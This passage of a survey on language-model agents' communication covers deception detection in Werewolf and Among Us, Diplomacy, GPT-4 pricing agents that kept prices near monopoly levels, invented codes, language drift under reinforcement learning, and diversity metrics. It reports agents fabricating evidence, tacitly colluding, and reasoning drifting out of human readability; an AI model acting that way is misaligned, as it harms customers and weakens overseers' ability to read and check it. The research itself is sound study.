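Other researchers ask the agents to identify deception. In *WOLF* (2025), both the speaker and the other players label each statement as deceptive or not. The speaker's label is a self-report, with the same weakness as the private plans in the experiments on broken announcements, while the other players' labels measure suspicion. A third approach uses a model's internal activations instead of words. *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes work by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who detected deception in Among Us this way.

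### How wolves talk

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,404 public speeches from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. Each game had 12 players, some with special roles, such as the seer, who learns each night whether one player is a wolf. Special roles shape what players talk about, so a classifier that separates wolves from other players may only be recognising the topic. A simple classifier separated wolves from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy, but it also separated ordinary villagers from the special roles on their own side with 89.8% accuracy.

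Cui and colleagues therefore compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers and adjusted for the model and the length of the speech. They counted words from twelve lists, including lists for certainty and aggression. Wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty, but the differences were tiny. The gap for certainty was 0.074 matches per 100 words, or about one extra match in every 1,350.

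Wolves also scored higher for emotional language, almost entirely because the Chinese word *tai* ("too") was on the list of emotional intensifiers. One wolf, for instance, called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". Without *tai*, the difference in scores fell from 0.139 to 0.002. Scores from the list also correlated only weakly (0.16) with how emotional human readers found the same speeches.

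Human ratings gave clearer results. Three people who knew the game rated 392 speeches on scales from 0 to 3 without knowing the speakers' roles. They rated wolves 0.42 points higher for excessive self-defence and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy. The raters agreed closely, with reliability coefficients between 0.87 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, they judged only how the speeches sounded. Nobody checked whether the statements were true, which can't be inferred from the speaker's role.

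Language models were weaker judges. Given four labelled examples, five models each guessed the speaker's side for 480 single speeches, half of them by wolves. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is too unreliable for deciding whether a particular player is a wolf, let alone whether a statement is a lie. In a real game the judge would have the whole conversation to go on, which might help.

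To test whether the role itself changes the language, Cui and colleagues took 200 moments from these games at which a villager had spoken, and had six models write the speech again as either a villager or a wolf. Given the same conversation, models playing a wolf trying to speak like a villager used 0.164 more words of certainty per 100 words than models playing a villager. The prompt changed both the identity and the goal, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but differences in the earlier conversation can't explain the result.

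### Changing the wording and nothing else

Li and colleagues tested whether an agent's wording affects what other agents do. In their version of Werewolf, an agent first chooses a structured act, such as recommending that the village execute player 1, and then turns it into a sentence, so they could rewrite the sentence without changing the act. They took 289 pairs of a player and a day from 30 games, and replayed each day with all of that player's statements rewritten in narrower, similar or wider language. Automatic checks compared each rewrite with the original to make sure it kept the same names, reasons and recommendations.

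Their tests of the rewriting method are among the few to measure variety of wording in a hidden-role game. They used MATTR, the average share of different words in a window that slides along the text. MATTR was 0.015 lower in the narrow version than in the neutral paraphrase, and 0.019 higher in the wide version. These differences look small, but two human readers correctly ordered all 14 pairs of narrow and wide passages. The versions also differed in how rare their words were.

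The other agents hardly reacted. Their trust in the speaker changed by at most 0.03 points more, on a ten-point scale, than it did in replays of the unchanged text. Both the narrow and the wide version changed about four percentage points more of the other players' votes than the neutral paraphrase did, but only about two points more than the unchanged text did. No effect remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Blunt and friendly rewrites also made no consistent difference in another 2,890 replays.

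All the agents were copies of one DeepSeek model. Each replay lasted only a day, so a slow loss of trust could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that richer language makes an agent more persuasive. Without the unchanged replays, a researcher might have attributed chance changes in the votes to the new wording.

*MINDGAMES* came close to measuring variety in ordinary play. It converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the response's meaning, then averaged each agent's embeddings and compared the averages. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, every pair of agents had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. In Mafia, the top four agents fell into two groups, but their ratings did not divide the same way. This method measures how much agents differ from each other, but averaging removes the variety within each agent's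 own speech. An agent that repeats one sentence can have the same average as one that says many different things around the same theme.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, every player's role is public, but all of them have reasons to lie. Seven players each command a European power in the years before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Armies usually need another player's support to advance, but no promise is binding.

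Meta's CICERO, published in 2022, played Diplomacy by combining a language model with a separate planning program. The planner chose moves, and the language model, trained on messages from human games, wrote messages to fit those moves. In 40 online games, CICERO scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. It is weak evidence about what a general-purpose model would do on its own, because Meta trained the system for this one game and the planning happened outside the language model.

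Alliances and betrayals are unusually easy to count in Diplomacy, because the game's records show when one player's armies support another's and when they later attack. A researcher can therefore identify a betrayal without interpreting any messages. Persuasion is harder to measure, because the researcher needs to know what the listener would have done without the message. Researchers could estimate this by replaying the turn without the message, much as Li and colleagues replayed days in Werewolf.

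The messages can then serve as evidence about the moves. In a 2015 study of human players, cited by Cui and colleagues, Niculae and colleagues found that sudden changes in the balance of politeness, positive sentiment or talk of future plans in conversations between allies tended to come before a betrayal. These features describe tone and content, and can all change without the wording becoming more or less varied.

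### Competitive and monopoly prices

Price setting has a clearer benchmark than hidden-role games, because economists can calculate what competing sellers should charge. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, two agents sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. If an agent charges *p* and its rival charges *r*, the agent sells

*q* = 100 × e^((2 − *p*)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *p*)/0.25) + e^((2 − *r*)/0.25) + 1)

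units, and earns *p* − 1 on each. The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither. A lower price attracts customers from the rival and from this last group.

The competitive price, about 1.47, is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly price, about 1.92, is what a single owner of both firms would charge. The table shows the profits at these prices and what happens if A undercuts a rival that charges the monopoly price.

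| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

This is a social dilemma between the sellers. Both earn more when they charge 1.92 than when they charge 1.47, but each would gain by undercutting the other. In a repeated game, the threat of a price war can keep prices high. Competition authorities worry about this kind of cooperation because customers pay the higher prices.

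The agents ran on GPT-4 and did not know the demand formula. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to the last 100 rounds, wrote down plans and insights for its next turn, and set a price. The agents could not send messages. One version of the prompt repeated that the agent should maximise long-run profit. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Each version had 21 runs.

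Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They were much higher with the prompt that repeated the profit goal, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the two sellers' joint profits came close to the monopoly maximum. Fish and colleagues call this algorithmic collusion, using the term broadly for high prices that nobody designed the agents to maintain. In a 2026 version of the paper, they report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

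### Reading the sellers' plans

Fish and colleagues also split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. They used embeddings to compare these with example sentences about avoiding or starting a price war, and 221 were closer to the ones about avoiding it. About 60% of those 221 came from agents with the prompt that led to higher prices. This fits the idea that agents keep prices high to avoid retaliation, but fewer than 0.3% of all the sentences mentioned price wars.

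A plan might also just describe a decision without influencing it. To test this, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes and had it set the price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average over 3,024 trials. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038 over 4,032 trials. Deleting the notes may itself have changed the price, but it happened in both tests, so the difference of 0.077 between them is good evidence that the agents act on the content of their plans. This difference is about a sixth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

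The evidence that the agents punish price cuts is weaker. With the prompt that led to higher prices, an agent lowered its next price by about 0.10 for every 1.00 that its rival had cut, and about half of any change carried over to the following round. At these rates, an agent that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one round would gain about 7 points of profit at once and lose fewer than 3 points in total afterwards. Such a mild punishment would not deter a seller that could calculate it. The rates are averages over ordinary price changes, so agents may react more strongly to a deep cut, but they may also overestimate the risk of a price war.

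Finally, Fish and colleagues compared the content of the plans under the two prompts by using embeddings to sort all the sentences into 20 groups by meaning. Agents with the profit prompt wrote more about maintaining prices and reacting to the competitor, and the others wrote more about undercutting and exploring. The groups could also be used to measure variety, since an agent with diverse plans would spread its sentences more evenly over them.

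### When high prices need another explanation

The design of the agent can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, in which the sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the competitive price is close to cost. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full price history, as in the earlier experiment, still kept prices high when they played each other. When agents instead read a summary every 25 rounds and assigned probabilities to different prices, they moved towards the competitive level. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

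When Bichler and colleagues paired agents of different designs, one agent sometimes kept its price high while the other learned to stay just below it. Both prices could stay above cost without settling at a fixed level. An average price would not show this pattern, and neither would a test in which copies of the same agent play each other.

High prices alone are not evidence of a strategy to avoid price wars. UCB, one of the standard learning algorithms that Bichler and colleagues tested, tracks only its own past profits and does not model its rival. Two copies of it still ended up 93% of the way from cost to the highest permitted price. The experiments with inserted plans are therefore more informative than the prices, because they show that at least part of the language models' pricing follows from what the models write.

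Sellers can also avoid competing on price by dividing markets among themselves, as agents did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when choosing how much of several goods to supply. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models could communicate by means other than prices and used them to collude.

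## Languages that agents invent or alter

In the games described so far, agents that could send messages wrote in a language they already knew, usually English. Researchers have also given agents meaningless symbols to see whether they invent a language, and trained agents on games to see how this affects their English.

### The referential game

Most experiments on invented languages use the referential game. A sender sees a target object and writes a message, which a receiver uses to pick the target from several candidates. Both players score only if the receiver is right, so the sender has no reason to lie. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026), for example, each message is a string of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and the players have to work out what the symbols mean. The difficulty is agreeing on a code that can tell many objects apart,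 whereas the naming game requires agreement on only one word.

The first artificial players were small neural networks that started without any language. In 2017, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni showed that two such networks can develop a working code by trial and error. Other researchers reported codes that people could interpret, but Kottur, Moura and colleagues found that such codes do not arise by themselves (*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, 2017). Their networks solved the task, but mostly with codes that made no sense to people. When the networks had plenty of symbols, they could give each object its own symbol, so they did not need to combine a word for a colour with a word for a shape. More human-like codes appeared only when the researchers restricted the vocabulary and removed one agent's memory.

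Some researchers still prefer networks that start untrained. *Emergent language*, a survey of the field, argues that these agents could come to understand the world more deeply than models trained on text, because they experience what communication is for. Researchers can also study the agents' languages much as they would foreign ones. In *Communicating in Emergent Language with an Induced Morphological Phrasebook*, Boldt and Mortensen extracted a phrasebook of message fragments and their meanings, and built simple rule-based agents that used it to communicate with the networks. When they removed parts of the rules, they found that the languages relied on repetition and on the order of the fragments to convey meaning. A measure of variety would count such repetition as a lack of vocabulary, even though it can be informative.

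### Measuring structure

Topographic similarity measures whether similar meanings have similar signals. Take four objects and three possible languages for them:

| Object | Orderly | Swapped | Two-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | ka | ka | ka |
| red square | ko | mo | ka |
| blue circle | ma | ma | ma |
| blue square | mo | ko | ma |

In the orderly language, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The swapped language exchanges the words for the two squares. The two-word language names only the colour.

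Topographic similarity is the correlation between two distances, measured for each pair of objects. The first is the number of features that differ, and the second is the number of letters one would have to change to turn one object's word into the other's.

| Pair | Features that differ | Orderly | Swapped | Two-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
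| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Topographic similarity** | | **1** | **−0.5** | **0.5** |

For the swapped language, both columns average 4/3. The products of each pair's two deviations from that average add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3, so the correlation is (−2/3) ÷ (4/3) = −0.5.

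The score does not measure how well a language works. The two-word language scores higher than the swapped language, but a receiver who knows it has to guess the shape, and is right only half the time when all four objects are candidates. The swapped language has a different word for every object, so a receiver who knows it is always right.

Structure mainly helps learners. Somebody who has learned "ka", "ko" and "ma" in the orderly language can work out "mo", while a learner of the swapped language has to memorise all four words. In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues found in experiments with networks that new listeners learned the more structured languages more easily, but that structure did not predict how well a language worked for new objects.

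### Language models as learners

When people learn an artificial language from one another in a chain, it tends to become more structured. Each learner sees only part of the language and has to reconstruct the rest, so words that follow a pattern are more likely to be passed on.

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef tested whether the same happens with language models, using Llama 3 70B as both sender and receiver. They started with languages whose words had no internal structure. The languages gained some structure as the agents used them in a referential game, and the agents could communicate successfully. Passing a language from one generation of agents to the next made it easier to learn, but could also produce degenerate vocabularies, in which many objects shared a word. The two-word language above has the same fault. It is easy to learn because it leaves out half of what the receiver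 needs to know.

The chain experiment in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) used topographic similarity to select the vocabularies that survived. A rise in that score along the chain may therefore partly reflect the selection.

In a 2025 follow-up, Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs. All three kinds of pair developed vocabularies that worked. Languages shaped for models varied less than those shaped for people, and mixed pairs developed more human-like conventions than pairs of models did.

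### Two different models build a code

Two copies of a model may agree with each other because they have the same habits. Anand and colleagues therefore used GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver. An optimiser changed each player's prompt separately and left the models' weights unchanged. It had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the player's scored rounds and rewrite its prompt, and it kept the new version if it scored better.

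In the first game, each object was a string of four letters from a set of eight, and each message had twelve binary symbols. The receiver chose from eight candidates. Three binary symbols can distinguish eight letters (2 × 2 × 2), so a code with three symbols per letter exactly fills the message.

A receiver can do fairly well here without knowing the code. If an object's second and third letters match, the second and third blocks of the message match too, so the receiver can rule out candidates whose second and third letters differ. Anand and colleagues calculated that this strategy would be right 58.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The table shows the players' accuracy on objects they had not seen before. The memory contained the last 19 rounds.

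| Prompts | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.3% | 24.6% |
| Rewritten during play without memory | 45.1% | – |
| Rewritten during play with memory | 90.6% | 89.2% |

The players needed the memory to develop the code but not to use it afterwards, because the optimiser had written the code into both prompts. Anyone can read the code there. It numbers the eight letters and writes each number in binary. Each percentage averages three tests of the same prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the procedure would succeed if repeated from the start.

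Shared habits may still explain part of the agreement, because Claude rewrote both prompts and binary numbering is an obvious choice. They can't explain all of it, since Claude also rewrote the prompts in the condition without memory, where the players did worse than the repetition strategy would have.

In the second game, objects had three letters from a set of six, and messages had only eight symbols. Each letter still needs three symbols, which makes nine in total, one too many. But there are 256 possible messages and only 216 objects, so a code exists if the sender treats the whole object as a number in base six. If k stands for 3, b for 5 and q for 4, then "kbq" is

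3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142

or 10001110 in binary. The receiver has to do this calculation backwards.

With 20 candidates, the players got at most 11.2% right, compared with 5% for random guessing. When Anand and colleagues put the sender's rule in the receiver's prompt, the receiver scored 96.8%, so it could use the code but had too little evidence to work it out. Its memory held an average of 1.17 successful rounds, and even a solver that knew what type of code to look for would usually need about three to identify the rule. The sender also used the same message for several objects.

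Anand and colleagues then penalised the sender for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the receiver's memory for longer and optimised the sender first. The sender settled on a base-six code in four of seven attempts. With a settled sender, the receiver learned the whole rule in one of ten runs when Claude rewrote the prompts, but in all four runs when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them. The players were the same, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the model that writes the prompts. The penalty also pushed the sender towards a separate message for each object, so this feature of the code did not emerge on its own.

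The two games also show why a topographic similarity score should be compared with the score of a perfect code on the same objects. The code in the first game scored 0.472, and a perfect code would have scored only 0.498. Even a perfectly regular code does not reach 1, because changing one letter can change one, two or three symbols. In the second game, a perfect base-six code scores only 0.183, because changing one letter can alter symbols throughout the message. Comparing raw scores between the games would make the base-six code look almost random.

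In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), one language model played both roles in an experiment on inventing a code. The agents' success depended on how many signals were available and on whether they could write down what they had learned and carry it forward. Anand and colleagues note that these agents usually relied on lookup tables, which work only for objects already in the table.

### New words when space is short

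Agents sometimes invent words even when they can use English. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), models that can process images described one of ten pictures to a receiver. The pictures were flags, everyday photographs or computer-generated scenes of geometric objects. In the plain version, the prompt limited the description's length but did not ask for new words.

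The next table gives the percentage of new words when the limit was one word, with the receiver's accuracy in brackets. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Flags | Photographs | Geometric scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46 (78) | 14 (91) | 64 (50) |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0 (70) | 0 (82) | 0 (51) |
| Pixtral 12B | 75 (9) | 62 (14) | 55 (11) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 (67) | 5 (79) | 0 (54) |

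New words almost disappeared when the limit was two words, so they are a response to the limit. They are emergent in the sense that the prompt did not ask for them.

There is little sign that the invented words helped. Pixtral invented the most words overall, but its receiver did about as well as random guessing. For the geometric scenes, GPT-4o invented most of its words and Qwen none, yet their accuracy was nearly the same. Some of the inventions also hardly count as a new language. A word counted as new if it was not in dictionaries or standard word lists, so "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat" qualified, although they only join two English words into one. Others, such as "blorple", mean nothing to a reader who does not know the code.

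Carmeli and colleagues told GPT-4o to invent a concise language for describing pictures. For flags, descriptions of about ten characters led to 89% accuracy in the invented language and 79% in ordinary English. The invented language also did better for photographs, but not consistently for geometric scenes. When the receiver did not know that the sender was using a special language, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percentage points for flags and by 30 to 40 for geometric scenes. The saving in length is partly due to how length was counted, because in one version of the experiment the sender gave the receiver its vocabulary beforehand, and this did not count towards the length.

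Models can shorten their reasoning in a similar way. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, several models proposed compact notations for working through problems, and the researchers kept those that led to correct answers with fewer tokens. This cut the number of tokens by a factor of about three to six, with accuracy close to that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. These results show that models can use a shorter language, but because brevity was again an explicit goal, they are weak evidence that models would develop one without being asked.

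### Signalling and listening

In a referential game with a good baseline, high accuracy shows that the receiver is using the messages, because it has no other source of information about the target. In most other games, agents can do well without using each other's messages. In 2019, Lowe and colleagues warned that a message can carry information even if no agent acts on it.

Suppose agent A writes "x" before it cooperates and "y" before it defects, and does each half of the time. The message then carries one bit of information about A's move. But if agent B always defects, the message has no effect on the game. A researcher who measured only the link between A's messages and A's moves would wrongly conclude that the agents were communicating.

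Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguished two properties, each with its own test:

- **Positive signalling** means that the message depends on what the sender has seen or is about to do. A researcher can test for it by calculating the mutual information between the messages and the sender's observations or actions.
- **Positive listening** means that the message changes what the receiver does. To test for it, a researcher replaces the message, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the probabilities of the receiver's actions change.

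A correlation between messages and the receiver's actions does not show that the receiver is listening, since both agents may be reacting to the same earlier event. In experiments with small networks, Lowe and colleagues found signalling without listening, where a network's messages were correlated with its own moves but did not affect the receiver's. One likely reason is that the same internal layers produced a network's messages and its moves, so training could link the two as a by-product.

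Several experiments on language model agents are in effect tests of signalling or listening. Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured signalling in the prisoner's dilemma, while Lorè and colleagues tested listening by replacing the latest message. Li and colleagues used Werewolf replays to test listening for wording alone.

### What training does to the wording

The agents in most of these experiments keep the same weights. But training that rewards agents for results can cause language drift, a change in how they write, because the reward doesn't depend on good English.

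In a well-known early case from 2017, Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained bots to negotiate. The bots first learned from conversations in which people divided up a set of objects, then practised against each other for points. When both bots learned at the same time, their language moved away from human English, so the researchers kept one bot fixed to prevent this. Drift can also change what words mean while leaving the vocabulary intact, as happened when Lazaridou and colleagues trained agents on referential games in a 2020 experiment. Counting the different words used would not detect that kind of drift.

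A more recent paper, *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trains a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters to play as a crewmate in the game Among Us. It rewards a speaker for how much its message raises the total probability that the living crewmates assign to the true impostor. For example, if three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 after it, the total rises from 0.9 to 1.6 and the speaker's reward is 0.7.

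To keep the messages in English, the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original model. For each token, the penalty is proportional to

log(probability in the trained model / probability in the original model)

If both models give a token the same probability, the penalty is zero. If the trained model gives a probability of 0.5 to a token that the original model would have given 0.001, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 6.2. When the researchers gave this penalty too little weight, all the models no longer wrote natural language after a few rounds of training. They produced random tokens and stopped improving, so they had not invented a useful private code.

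A second failure did produce a useful convention. When all crewmates learned at the same time, they sometimes learned to say nothing and output only blank lines. This left the impostor as the only player who spoke, and the crewmates voted it out. They won nearly every game this way against impostors that had not yet adapted. The crewmates' messages would score close to zero on any measure of linguistic diversity, although their silence revealed the impostor. Like Lewis and colleagues, the researchers solved the problem by keeping one crewmate fixed, since a convention fails if one crewmate doesn't follow it.

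With these safeguards, the agents wrote relevant English. They accused suspects by name and cited who had been in which room, and they won twice as often as agents trained only on the result of the game. They also made up evidence when it helped to convince others, even when they were accusing the true impostor. The researchers describe the loss of English but do not measure it, so it is unclear how much variety the successful agents lost.

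### How far can language drift?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analysed drift in models that learn alone. They compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples that include the reasoning. In the kind of reinforcement learning they studied, the model earns a reward only if its final answer is correct, so it can write anything before the answer. They define drift as

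LD(π) = E[KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

where P(· | x) gives the probabilities of what people would write in response to a prompt x, π(· | x) gives the model's probabilities, and E is the average over prompts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the model gives a very low probability to text that people often write. Sullivan and Koller prove that this quantity has an upper limit under supervised fine-tuning but none under reinforcement learning. The proof shows what training permits, not what it usually causes.

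They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can achieve, and conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning in more capable models. This conclusion goes further than the proof, because their definition covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time and give one particular wrong answer otherwise. A model that writes exactly the same reasoning as people but is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of

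0.8 × ln(0.8/0.999) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.001) ≈ 0.88

although not a word of its reasoning has changed. As its accuracy approaches 100%, its drift grows without limit. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers, and argue that a correct answer after incorrect reasoning would mean that the reasoning has changed its meaning. But people's reasoning is sometimes correct, and a model could improve simply by producing that reasoning more often.

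Their experiments provide more direct evidence about wording. They trained three small models on school-level maths problems, with five runs for each model and type of training. Other models then tried to guess the final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. The reasoning of Llama and Gemma was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even when the two versions solved about the same number of problems. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

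Sullivan and Koller think that language drifts when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems. Before training, Qwen already answered about 61% of the questions correctly, but it often went on to write further questions of its own, so it mainly had to learn when to stop. Llama and Gemma started below 10%. This explanation fits the results, but Qwen was the only one of the three models whose language did not drift.

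Copies of Llama or Gemma trained in separate reinforcement learning runs also had more trouble following each other's reasoning than copies trained with supervised fine-tuning did, although they had started from the same model and trained on the same problems. Each copy's reasoning seems to have changed in a different way. The test measures how well a reader can follow the text, not how varied it is, and reasoning that nobody can follow may be either repetitive or varied.

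## How the diversity of text is measured

To measure how varied a conversation is, a researcher first has to choose which pieces of text to compare. Suppose two agents, A and B, share a lake. In every round of every run of the game, A writes "I'll take three fish and leave seven" and B writes "the lake needs rest so let's stop".

| Level | What to compare | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Within a message | The words of one message | No word occurs twice |
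| Within one agent's messages | A's messages with each other | All identical |
| Between agents | A's words with B's | No word in common |
| Between repeated games | One game's dialogue with another's | Identical |
| Over time | Later rounds with earlier ones | Nothing new after round one |

This conversation would score as highly varied in a study that looked only at single messages or only at the difference between the agents, but as completely repetitive in one that compared rounds or games.

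### Counting words and phrases

The simplest measures count tokens and types. A token is a single occurrence of a word, and a type is a distinct word, so "the more the better" has four tokens and three types.

Two invented dialogues illustrate how the measures work. Each has four messages of six words. In the looping dialogue, A writes "we should share the water fairly", B replies "yes we should share the water", and then each repeats its message. The varied dialogue opens with the same message from A, but B answers "agreed but my field needs more", A offers "take three buckets before noon today", and B ends with "then you get the water tomorrow".

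| Measure | Looping | Varied | More variety gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.29 | 0.92 | a higher value |
| The same, in a moving window of 12 words | 0.58 | 1.00 | a higher value |
| Distinct-2 | 0.30 | 0.95 | a higher value |
| Self-BLEU (words and pairs) | 1.00 | 0.13 | a lower value |
| Word entropy, in bits | 2.75 | 4.42 | a higher value |
| Compression ratio (simplified) | 2.67 | 1.04 | a lower value |
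| Distance between the agents' vocabularies | 0.17 | 0.83 | a higher value |

The type-token ratio is the number of types divided by the number of tokens. Here it is 7/24 for the looping dialogue and 22/24 for the varied one. Distinct-n is the same ratio for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Each dialogue has 20 pairs of neighbouring words within its messages, so distinct-2 is 6/20 for the looping dialogue and 19/20 for the varied one.

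The MATTR score that Li and colleagues used in Werewolf averages this ratio over a sliding window. The window has to be long enough to contain the repetition. A 12-word window covers one full turn of the loop, so it always contains the same 7 types. A 6-word window would give the looping dialogue a score of 0.96, because few words recur within such a short stretch.

Self-BLEU measures how much the messages overlap. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it scores a text by the share of its n-grams that also occur in reference texts. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) defines self-BLEU as the average score when every other text in the collection serves as a reference:

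Self-BLEU = (1/n) × Σᵢ BLEU(textᵢ, all the other texts)

BLEU usually counts n-grams of up to four words, but this example uses only single words and pairs. In the varied dialogue, the first message shares two of its six words and one of its five pairs with the other messages. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these shares, √(2/6 × 1/5) = 0.26. The last message also scores 0.26 and the two in the middle score zero, so the average is 0.13.

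Word entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct word's share of the tokens. It measures how hard it is to guess a word picked at random from the text. The effective number of words, 2^H, is how many equally common words would give the same entropy. It is 6.7 for the looping dialogue and 21.4 for the varied one.

Compression programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size. On a text of 24 words, gzip's fixed overhead would hide the difference, so the table uses a simplified measure in which each pointer counts as one word. The looping dialogue shrinks to nine items: the six words of the first message, "yes", a pointer to "we should share the water" and a pointer to the first two messages together.

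Shuffling all the words of the looping dialogue would leave its type-token ratio and word entropy unchanged, but distinct-2 would probably rise and the text would compress less well. Many of the other measures overlap. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib and colleagues (2024) compared such scores on news summaries and found that the compression ratio correlated with most of the scores based on n-grams. It correlated only weakly with self-BLEU, so they recommend reporting both, together with a count of long phrases that recur across texts.

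A diversity measure can give opposite results for whole dialogues and for one speaker's messages. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had six models write customer-support dialogues in three languages. In Estonian, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest self-BLEU of the six for whole dialogues (0.05), which suggests the most varied text, but the highest for the support agent's messages alone (0.43), which suggests the most repetitive. In Finnish, it scored 0.24 on both. The scores also depend on what counts as a word. Chung and Freienthal reduced inflected words to their dictionary form before counting, which matters a great deal in languages with many case endings.

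### Differences between agents

Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, measured variety within agents and between them separately. For variety within an agent, they used the type-token ratio of all its posts and the share of posts that began with a unique run of five words. For the difference between two agents, they counted how often each agent used each word and calculated

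distance = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

where **a** and **b** are the two lists of counts. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the agents use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. In the varied dialogue, each agent uses 12 words once and they share "the" and "water", so the distance is 1 − 2/12 = 0.83. In the looping dialogue, each agent uses six words twice and they share five, so it is 1 − 5/6 = 0.17.

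Their agents wrote posts on a simulated social network, with no payoffs. Changing the instruction on how to act, for instance from careful to impulsive, had little effect on the variety within each agent's posts, but it changed the distance between agents more than replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o did. More detailed personas hardly changed the wording within or between agents. They widened the range of opinions in the posts, which these word counts cannot measure.

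### Comparing meanings

"Take as much as you like" and "help yourself to any amount" share no words but mean nearly the same thing. To compare meanings, researchers calculate the cosine similarity between the messages' embeddings rather than between their word counts.

The simplest score is the average similarity over all pairs of messages. For illustration, suppose an embedding model gives the two different messages in the looping dialogue a similarity of 0.9, and every pair in the varied dialogue 0.3. Two of the six pairs in the looping dialogue are identical messages, so its average is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.9)/6 = 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the varied dialogue. If a researcher compared only neighbouring messages, a dialogue in which each agent repeated its own sentence could look varied, as long as the two sentences were dissimilar.

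Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a different way of combining the similarities. They put the similarities between all n texts in a table K, with ones on the diagonal, and divide it by n. The eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix add up to 1 and show how the collection divides into independent directions of variation. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

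The score ranges from 1, if all texts are the same, to n, if they have nothing in common, so it can be read as an effective number of different texts. The looping dialogue has two eigenvalues above zero, 0.95 and 0.05, and scores 1.2. The varied dialogue has one eigenvalue of 0.475 and three of 0.175, and scores 3.6 out of a possible 4.

Average similarity has two weaknesses that the Vendi score avoids. First, it changes less and less as variety grows. If an agent divides its messages evenly between two, four or eight unrelated topics, the average dissimilarity rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then only to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles each time. Second, average similarity ignores how features of the messages are combined. Suppose each message is about water or money and is either polite or blunt. Two messages have a similarity of 1 if both topic and tone match, 0.5 if one matches and 0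 if neither does. One agent is always polite about water and blunt about money, while another uses all four combinations equally often. Over many messages, the average similarity is 0.5 for both agents, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.8 for the second.

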